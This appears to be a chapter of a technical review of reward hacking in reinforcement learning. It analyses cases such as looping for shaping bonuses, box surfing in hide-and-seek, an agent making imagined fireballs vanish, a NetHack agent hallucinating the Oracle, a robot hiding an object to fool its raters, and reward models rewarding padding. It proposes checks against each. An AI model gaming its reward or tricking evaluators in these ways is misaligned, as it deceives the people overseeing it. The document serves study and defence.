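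The cryptographic grader shows why the exact formula matters. It had to judge whether an agent's program could tell valid test cases from invalid ones, and its designers had apparently seen the danger of constant answers, because it *multiplied* the pass rates on the two kinds. A constant answer then earns 1 × 0 = 0. But a program that answers "invalid" at random with probability $p$ has expected pass rates of $p$ and $1-p$, and their product is $p(1-p)$, which reaches 1/4 for a fair coin. Under Youden's $J$ the same program gets $p + (1-p) - 1 = 0$ on average, whatever $p$ is. (In a small group of cases a guesser can still be lucky, so a grader that rounds negative values of $J$ up to zero would go on paying it something.)

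### Loops and shaping rewards

CoastRunners is an example of an older problem with reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra reward for intermediate steps. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent on a short track. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. After 200 steps back and forth, it has earned as much as it would for reaching the goal, and it can keep going.

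Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses along a path cancel in pairs:

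$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})] = \Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the path is a loop, $s_n$ is the same state as $s_0$ and the total bonus is zero. On Klassen's track, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back now loses 4. One step forward and one step back lose 2 in total, the same as before the bonus.

The guarantee also holds when $\gamma$ is below 1. Klassen shows that shaping changes the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The same amount is subtracted from every action available in that state, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization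 are Equivalent* showed that potential-based bonuses have the same effect on learning as better initial Q-value estimates, so the agent can't keep collecting reward from them.

Krakovna and colleagues correctly cite CoastRunners as a case of shaping that was not potential-based, but replacing the target points with a potential would not have been enough. The score was the agent's whole reward, so with only potential-based shaping in its place, every policy would have been equally good. OpenAI would also have needed a reward for finishing the race.

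An agent can collect the same reward repeatedly if the designer rewards a gain but doesn't penalize the matching loss. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the 1996 game Pokémon Red, in which a player raises a team of creatures to fight others. The agents got a reward whenever a creature regained health and no penalty when it lost health. Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur settled into fights with wild Zubats. Each side had a move that drains health from the other, so the fights went on almost endlessly and kept producing healing rewards. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and none of them reached Cerulean City, the second big milestone.

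When Pleines and colleagues trained new Bulbasaur agents without the healing reward, the number of heals fell to about 9 and 26% of the agents got to the city. This is close to a blocking test, but they retrained the agents instead of holding the old policy fixed. With other starting creatures, removing the reward generally made performance worse, because the agents stopped visiting the healing centres that also serve as restart points. Subtracting reward for lost health, as a potential-based reward would, might have kept the incentive to heal without rewarding the loop of losing and regaining health.

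This case only partly fits the category. The designers named three triggers for the reward (gaining a level, visiting a healing centre and using a potion) and reasoned that all of them help progress. Some other agents farmed the reward by fighting near the first town and going home to the player's mother to heal. That is close to what the designers had in mind, so they seem to have misjudged how much reward it would give. The Zubat fights may instead reflect a route the designers missed, because healing by draining an opponent isn't on their list.

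*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards, which lack the theoretical guarantee of potential-based ones.

### Watching the flowers

An earlier Pokémon agent also got stuck collecting a small repeated reward, but for a different reason. Peter Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, wanted the agent to explore, so he rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program stored shrunken screenshots and gave a reward whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them. The agent soon left the starting room, but it then stopped in a part of the first town because the animated water, flowers and people walking about there kept combining into screens that counted as new.

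Whidden expected the agent to earn reward by moving, which would bring up new screens. He could see the animations but had not realized that they could also count as novel, so this case is classed as a missing link in his causal reasoning. A better estimate of the reward from exploration would not have helped him, because the agent was earning reward while standing still. Raising the novelty threshold removed these repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

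Pleines and colleagues, including Whidden, later gave the agent a reward of 0.005 for each new map coordinate instead, once per episode. Animations can't trigger this reward, so the old route was closed, but the reward could still be set too high or too low. When they multiplied it by ten as an experiment, the agents did almost nothing but explore and avoided battles to save steps. Only 4% beat the first gym leader, compared with 99% at the original setting.

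### Stronger agents and mispriced rewards

Faulty rewards can go unnoticed as long as the agent is too weak to exploit them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of this, using networks that are small by today's standards. They wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the network and, in some cases, the length of training or the precision of the agent's actions. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

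In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks parked it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the parked car never finished its commute.

Pan and colleagues call a reward "misweighted" if it contains the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, which is the closest category in their scheme to a known route that earned more reward than expected. True reward fell as networks grew under only one of their four misweighted rewards, compared with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too small an area. Nine hand-made examples can't establish that misweighting is the milder fault, and one of the three misweighted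 rewards that seemed harmless, in Riverraid, did do damage when the agent trained for longer.

A high correlation between the faulty reward and the true one did little to prevent hacking. In most of Pan and colleagues' environments, the two were positively correlated even for the trained agents, yet hacking still occurred. The NetHack organisers had relied on the same kind of correlation. Pan and colleagues' results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but later evidence supports the direction of their findings. Dharna and colleagues conclude from more recent cases that foundation models can make these failures worse.

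### Pricing the exploit in advance

The easiest check is to score policies that make no attempt at the task. Zarov and colleagues now require that constant, empty, always-failing and do-nothing submissions score about zero, and they enforce this with automated tests. Such a test would have caught the problems in the graphics driver and interpreter cases before training began. These submissions all give fixed answers, so the tests should also include a random guesser, which exposed the flaw in the cryptographic grader. For NetHack, the equivalent is a simple program that never takes the stairs down. If that program ranks fairly well, the score is a poor measure of progress.

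A trivial policy would not have found the lagoon exploit in CoastRunners, because circling the lagoon takes skill and good timing. Finding such an exploit means checking whether the agent can repeat each event that adds reward, and how long that takes. This check is worth doing routinely, since Pan and colleagues mention three more Atari games, Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which other researchers saw agents looping for small repeated rewards.

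A rough calculation can show a designer when to look for a route that yields more reward than intended play. In Pleines and colleagues' reward function, completing an event in the story gives 2, and restoring one creature from no health to full health gives 2.5. Skilled human players completed about 50 events in roughly 16,800 steps, or one every 330 or so. Ignoring discounting and the other rewards, any way of losing and regaining that much health in less than about 420 steps yields more reward than playing the story as well as a skilled human.

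The calculation covers only the loops the designer can think of. Whidden's novelty reward appeared to have none, since it was supposed to reward each screen only once. To discover that the flowers triggered reward, he would have had to leave an agent idle at various places on the map, including outdoors, and check whether its reward went up.

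## Simulator faults, software wrappers and physical surroundings

A reward can measure exactly what the designer wants and still reinforce the wrong behaviour if the agent's environment allows something the designer thought impossible. That environment may be a simulator, the software wrapper that connects a simulator to the training program, or a real laboratory. The StarCraft agents that left the controlled area found a gap in a wrapper.

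The designer of a hand-written simulator usually knows the variables, because they are all in the code, but misses a connection between them. In a laboratory, designers tend to miss the variable itself, because many influences there have never been listed.

### Hide-and-seek in a simulated arena

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, nobody earned anything and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

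In the first versions of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so that they always won. OpenAI's video captions, as reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, say the hiders ran with a box and that this was rare. OpenAI's team put walls around the arena and added a penalty of 10 for any agent that strayed outside an 18-metre square.

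The designers had given hiders time to run away and expected them to use objects as cover. They underestimated how well running away and using cover would work together on an endless floor. This is a misjudged route, though the evidence for what the designers expected dates from after the exploit.

In the enclosed arena, the two teams kept learning to counter each other's tactics. After 25 million games, the hiders built forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last stage, but after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' fort.

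Surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it is off the ground. If it grabs the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor this way, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull it forward. The designers had built the movement force, the grab action and the boxes, but had not connected a rider's movement to the box's, so the verdict is a missing link. OpenAI wrote that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported", and Bowen Baker says in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that the team did not expect box surfing.

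Nobody repaired the simulator, but after 458 million games, by Quanta Magazine's count, the hiders learned to lock the boxes before building their fort. This only partly prevented surfing. The hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Whether surfing was a hack is also debatable, since Baker and colleagues present it as a stage of progress but also list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

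Hiders found another trick that relied on the physics engine. By pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, they could force it through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. The designers knew that agents could push ramps and that the arena had walls, but they had treated the walls as solid and did not know that a push could send a ramp through one, which makes this another missing link. The penalty for leaving the arena did not prevent the trick because it applied only to agents. In a simpler arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would have discouraged the trick, but they don't say whether the ramps prompted that rule.

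A variant of the game showed that penalties can slow an exploit without removing its route. Seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost the same amount. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner before play began and boxed them in. The designers had missed that the rule freezing the seekers did not stop other agents from moving them.

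The variant already had a small penalty for hiders who went near the walls after the preparation phase, and the trick appeared after 70 billion training samples. Without the penalty, it appeared after 35 billion. When the penalty applied throughout the game, it appeared after 140 billion, and the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers away with a long box.

A rule in the wrapper can also keep a route from being found. Training environments for walking robots usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed that rule because they wanted to find as many different gaits as possible. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had thought it impossible to walk without either foot touching the ground. The simulated robot immediately fell over and moved forward on its hips, with its feet off the ground almost all the time. They had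 not foreseen that the robot could move this way, but because they were looking for unusual gaits, the result was more a discovery than a hack.

### Doom inside a neural network

Some simulators are neural networks whose rules nobody wrote. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built one for a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, then trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside these predictions.

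In some games during early trials, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. The controller's movements changed the internal state of the predicting network, which changed the predicted fireballs and therefore the predicted survival time. The controller could also access that internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the game engine's memory.

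They had assumed that the learned model was accurate enough to replace the game. They knew it was only approximate, but apparently had not considered that the player's steps could affect whether monsters fire. This case is therefore a missing link, though it may instead be a misjudged route, since earlier researchers had already used uncertainty estimates to guard against errors in learned models.

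To fix this, they made the predictions more random, using a setting called temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where an agent playing at random survives for 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
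| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The top row shows a slightly different fault from the fireball trick. At that temperature the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so a player who stood still would also have scored close to the maximum. Making fireballs vanish took skilful movement, so an idle player would not have revealed that fault. Testing the controller in the real game exposes both faults, even if the tester knows about neither.

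This is still standard advice. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that longer imagined runs expose a policy to more of the model's errors, and recommends evaluating the policy independently in the physical world rather than judging it by its imagined reward. Some recent systems also update the model as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits, so World-VLA-Loop feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), WoVR trains the model alongside the policy and starts imagined runs from selected frames to keep errors from building up.

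Long runs inside a learned model can produce useful skills if real experience keeps correcting the model. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy that practised only in imagined episodes of 1,400 ticks won 70.2% of its real games on one side of a ten-hero battle game. The researchers kept retraining the model on the policy's newest real games. They also built a debugger that plays the same actions in the real game and the model and compares every unit, which can show where the two diverge.

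### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a target frequency of 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second). Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so the experiment did without them. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, connected 10 transistors through a board of programmable switches and tested every candidate as a physical circuit.

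For outputs above 60 Hz the score was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big),$$

where $a$ is the average amplitude, $f$ the average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest readings, and $k$ a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 Hz a circuit earned only $a$. Oscillation almost never arises by chance in a network of transistors, so Layzell rewarded amplitude even when the output was noise, to get evolution started. The equipment took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, a window of 2 milliseconds.

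Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score, but on an oscilloscope the circuits' output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit board's printed tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms.

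The designers had assumed that a steady output at the right frequency must come from the circuit's own oscillation. The computers' radio emissions influenced the output, so the case counts as a missing variable. The designers had considered stray signals, and set the 60 Hz threshold to make sure they were not measuring the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. A coarse diagram with one node for "electrical interference" would therefore contain the variable. A diagram that separated mains hum from the computers' emissions would not, because the designers guarded only against hum. Even if the diagram had included the emissions, the directed-path rule would have missed them, as it missed the list of hidden diamonds, because the circuit could not change them.

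Other circuits on the board turned out to depend on their surroundings. Some used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when it was unplugged. Such a circuit worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed the explanation.

Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. The iron was not essential, although disconnecting it looks like a blocking test that showed it was. When the experimenters loaded such a circuit onto the board again, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if they set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a charge left by one particular order of switching.

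### Thompson's chip

Adrian Thompson's evolved chip did its task properly, but relied partly on influences that its circuit diagram does not show. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any outside components. The task is difficult because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the waves' periods are 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to distinguish the two waves perfectly.

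To find out which cells in the circuit mattered, Thompson clamped cells to constant values and left them clamped if this made no difference. Only 32 cells remained unclamped, and some of those had no wired path to the output. One cell sent its output to no other cell, yet clamping it severely damaged the circuit's performance. This is a blocking test, since the rest of the circuit stayed the same. It shows that the cell mattered but not how it affected the output. Thompson suggests that the effect travelled through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

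Either would be a variable missing from a diagram of cells and wires. The result was not reward hacking, however, because the chip did what Thompson wanted, and he had set out to let evolution use any physical behaviour the silicon offered. He had also calibrated the score to give zero to useless circuits that merely connected the input to the output. Early on, small measurement effects had given these circuits enough credit for the search to get stuck on them.

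Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, while another came within 0.1% of perfect. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He planned to score future circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly during evolution.

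### Checks that don't depend on knowing the exploit

The simplest check is a boundary check, which raises an alarm whenever an agent or object leaves the intended play area. In the hide-and-seek program, it would have caught both the endless running and the missing ramps, and the designer would only have had to decide where the arena ended. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, but not in which direction, and box movement rose only slightly when surfing began.

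Physical laws supply further alarms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) tells of simulated creatures that exploited a simulator's use of the Euler method, which calculates motion in small jumps and worked well for typical movement. A mass on a spring shows how such a method can go wrong. If the spring's natural frequency is $\omega$ and each jump lasts a time $h$, the method multiplies the energy at every step:

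$$E_{\text{next}} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E.$$

The energy grows by 1% a step when $h\omega = 0.1$ and doubles each step when $h\omega = 1$, so fast movement creates energy from nothing. An alarm on total energy would catch this, and so would rerunning the same motion with smaller time steps. At $h\omega = 0.1$, 100 steps multiply the energy by 2.7, but 200 steps of half the length cover the same time and multiply it by only 1.6.

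The same alarm would be useless for box surfing, because hide-and-seek agents always move by a force with no physical source. A narrower rule, that no agent may speed up sideways while off the floor, would catch it. A designer could write that rule by thinking about how agents move, without knowing anything about boxes.

A second physics engine would probably have exposed the ramp exploit, which depends on how the first one calculates contact. It might well have missed surfing, which comes from the agents' own movement rule, because the designers would probably have copied that rule across. Dharna and colleagues instead call surfing a bug in the physics simulator. A second simulator can also fail a legitimate solution. When researchers simulated Layzell's real oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. A solution that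 fails such a test depends on something outside the simulation, which may or may not be a cheat.

Shielding the board, or turning off every other machine nearby, would have been a more informative test of the radio circuits than moving the board to another room. Moving it would have been a good test only if the new room had no computers, but the computer that ran the evolution and set the switches would have moved with the board.

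Longer sampling needed no new equipment. If the readings over a longer window ranged from 20 to 30 kHz around an average of 25 kHz, the ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ would be 2/3, and the circuit would lose a third of the frequency part of its score. Giving every candidate a longer test would be slow. Thompson spent five seconds on each of 50 circuits for 5,000 generations, which comes to about two weeks. But only the winners need the longer test. It would have caught these radios because their output fluctuated, but it would have missed a circuit that picked up a steady 25 kHz broadcast.

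## Misleading sensors, human raters and learned judges

The evolved radio circuits scored well because 2 milliseconds of readings was too little to tell an oscillator from an amplified broadcast. The scoring code worked as written, but its input was misleading. Other agents have earned reward similarly, by changing the grader's input or by finding cases the grader gets wrong. The grader may be a program that reads a game's screen, a person watching a video, or a model trained to imitate people's judgements.

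### Reward that depends on observations

Everitt and colleagues call one form of this tampering with the reward function's input. In their model, the reward function has no direct access to the true state $S_t$. It receives only an observation, and it may use the whole history of observations and actions:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t;\,\Theta^R_t).$$

As before, $\Theta^O_t$ is the relationship between the state and the observation. The agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board changed this relationship by covering its lens with fake diamonds.

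Some changes to the relationship between the world and the agent's observations are harmless. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designer intended. They define the relationship in terms of task-relevant features, not the whole world. A camera with a picture taped in front of it still shows what is in front of it, but no longer shows where the diamonds are. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

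The first of their two proposed remedies is a reward function that uses the full history to check how the agent obtained its observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a designer can write the function to reward the agent only while it follows that policy. On their board, the agent would have to step up, step right and stop. They concede that this is impractical, because a designer who could specify the right policy could usually just program it.

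The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that plans ahead needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will observe next. On the board, adding a fifth fake diamond makes all the fakes disappear, so the agent still has to keep track of the real ones to predict what it will observe later.

Basing reward on the agent's beliefs works only under several assumptions. The observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task, or the agent has no reason to represent that progress in its beliefs. The agent must also evaluate its plans with its current predictive model, so that it gains nothing by altering that model. The reward function must stay fixed. The most demanding assumption is that the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that both assign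 90% probability to state 1. One represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other.

### Phantom items in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI researchers trained a model to imitate people playing in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how the agent earned a reward for every item on the way to the pickaxe, and one way this reward could mislead it. The quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs the table for its next tool.

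The agent exploited a different flaw to collect the reward for a crafting table. Dharna and colleagues report that if a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory anyway. The player can't use it, and the game doesn't record a crafting event, but the reward function counted the item as obtained. Without a working table, the agent could not make even a wooden pickaxe, so it stopped progressing.

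This case is classified as a missing link. The researchers deliberately gave the agent the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a human player, so their model included both the recipe book and the inventory. They had apparently not realised that a click in the recipe book could put an unusable item in the inventory.

The researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason their general imitation model failed to learn the steps before a pickaxe. A version that specialised in the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck on phantom crafting. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because the specialised version was probably also better at gathering wood and making tools. A blocking test would have kept the same agent and removed the reward for phantom items.

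The game's record of crafting events could have served as a second sensor. If the inventory gains a table but the game records no crafting event, something is wrong, unless the player picked up a table already standing in the world. Training took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, and the agents played roughly 1.4 million episodes, so comparing the two records on a small sample of early episodes would have added very little work.

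### A hallucinated Oracle

In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. They trained a reward model on a language model's preferences among the game's messages, then added its reward to the environment's own reward for reaching the Oracle. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

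The new agent apparently succeeded in about 30% of its attempts according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed near another monster without attacking. To a hallucinating character, monsters keep changing appearance. When the nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the environment marked the task complete.

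Eating the mold changed how the true state appeared in the observation, which is close to a pure case of input tampering. The success check received the same distorted observation as the agent, and the rest of the plan only required the agent to stay near a monster without fighting it, so the agent had little reason to keep its view clear.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task in which success did not count while the agent was hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate. This shows that it could solve the task without relying on hallucinations, but not how much the original agent gained from them. The original agent's behaviour gives a fairly good indication of that. It almost never left the first level, where the Oracle never appears, so nearly all of its successes must have come from hallucinations.

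An agent trained only on the environment's reward did not find the exploit. The language model's preferences favoured survival and exploration, which taught the agent to stay alive until a mold appeared. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that are harmless separately produced the exploit when combined. When they reworded the language model's prompt with little change in meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. One training run without the exploit is therefore weak evidence that a setup can't produce it.

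This is another missing link, but Klissarov and colleagues inherited it from the people who wrote the environment's success check. The game shows "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen when the character is hallucinating, but the check did not use this. The dungeon level would have been a good second sensor, since any meeting with the Oracle on level 1 must be false.

### The grasping robot's raters

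When OpenAI's robot hid the object behind its manipulator, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. The robot had exploited the lack of depth information in a single camera's picture. Every point on the line between the camera and the object appears at the same place in the picture, so a manipulator halfway along that line can look as though it has reached the object.

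A second camera at a different angle would have given the raters an independent view. To appear to touch the object in both pictures, the hand would have to be on both cameras' lines of sight to the object, which meet only at the object itself. The hand could still be at the object without holding it, so the raters would also need to see the robot lift the object.

The verdict is "misjudged route or missing link" because the answer depends on how detailed the causal diagram is. The researchers knew that raters judged video clips and that the robot's movements changed those clips, so in a diagram with a single arrow from movement to clip, they had the route and underestimated it. They may have missed a link if the diagram treats the hand's distance and its position in the picture as separate variables. OpenAI's account includes no earlier record that would settle the question.

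The robot's reward went up when its clips looked like successful grasps, and training reinforced whatever movements produced those clips. The robot did not need any concept of an evaluator for this to happen, though OpenAI describes such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators".

People also judged only a small part of what the agents did. In another task, OpenAI's method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience, and a learned model of the person's preferences scored the behavior the person didn't judge. Such a model can repeat a rater's mistakes on a large scale and make mistakes that no rater would.

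### Two paths through a reward model

Reward models for language models also learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and chooses the better one, $y^w$, over the worse one, $y^l$. The usual training method assumes that

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of either choice, and a 2-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ to fit the choices, but the data do not say why the person made them.

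Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw the problem as a causal graph with two paths:

$$(x,y) \to z^{c} \to r, \qquad (x,y) \to z^{nc} \to r.$$

The causal factors $z^c$ are the qualities that make a response good, such as correct reasoning. The non-causal factors $z^{nc}$ are irrelevant attributes, such as length or a flattering tone. If somebody pads a correct solution to a maths problem, $z^{nc}$ changes and $z^c$ does not, so the reward should stay the same. If the reward goes up, a language model can get a higher reward by padding its answers.

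Exploiting length is now a known route, and several earlier remedies explicitly penalise length or separate it out. Yang and colleagues point out that the designer must name the irrelevant feature in advance for such remedies to work. A feature that nobody has named would be a missing variable.

### Cutting the path from style to reward

Yang and colleagues' model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of a response into two parts, meant to hold $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$. The component that predicts reward receives only the $z^c$ part. Another component is trained to predict people's preferences from the $z^{nc}$ part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. A third component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the model can't just discard information.

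Researchers compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier designs. GoalRM learns representations that help distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and InfoRM tries to filter out information irrelevant to preference. In one experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to most of the preferred training responses and few of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase equally often to both kinds of response to see whether the reward models had learned to favour it.

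| Reward model | Maths pairs ranked correctly | Correct maths answers after training a language model on the reward | Change in ranking accuracy with the stock phrase (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | −1.7 points |

CausalRM did best on all three measures, though its lead over GoalRM in maths is under 2 points. More surprisingly, training on InfoRM's reward reduced the language model's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%, even though InfoRM ranked maths pairs almost as well as the standard model and resisted the stock phrase better. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward also diverged sharply from the number of correct answers. Neither a ranking test nor a test with one irrelevant phrase would have predicted these results.

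CausalRM's reward also hardly varied with the length of maths answers. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a good judge's scores *should* vary with length if the longer answers in the sample are better or worse. Moreover, the training objective does not identify length as irrelevant. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so training favours encoding it in $z^c$. So although the stock phrase had little effect in the experiment, the method does not guarantee the same for other features.

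Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, strengthen the desirable path instead. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone. The decoder sees four responses to each prompt, so it learns to rely on what they share and to ignore quirks of style. A large reconstruction error $s(x,y)$ suggests that the response has strayed from what the prompt asked. Including this error in training gives, in effect, the reward

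$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,s(x,y),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the correction.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 72.46% to 74.54%, but an earlier method that adds artificial training examples reached 75.51%. When Lu and colleagues used the larger reward model to choose the best of eight answers, the answers became slightly shorter and their win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 40.99%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%.

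Accuracy on safety questions fell at both sizes. A good answer to a harmful request may be a refusal, which departs from what the prompt asked for, so Lu and colleagues switch off the correction in extreme cases. They also warn that their score may favour an answer that stays on topic but is false.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Lu and colleagues tested their reward model with pairs of answers that had the same content but different lengths. A judge unaffected by length would pick each kind about 50% of the time. The ordinary reward model scored 24.6% and the corrected one 48.0%. This is the most direct check for a path from style to reward, because the experimenter changes $z^{nc}$ and tries to keep $z^c$ fixed.

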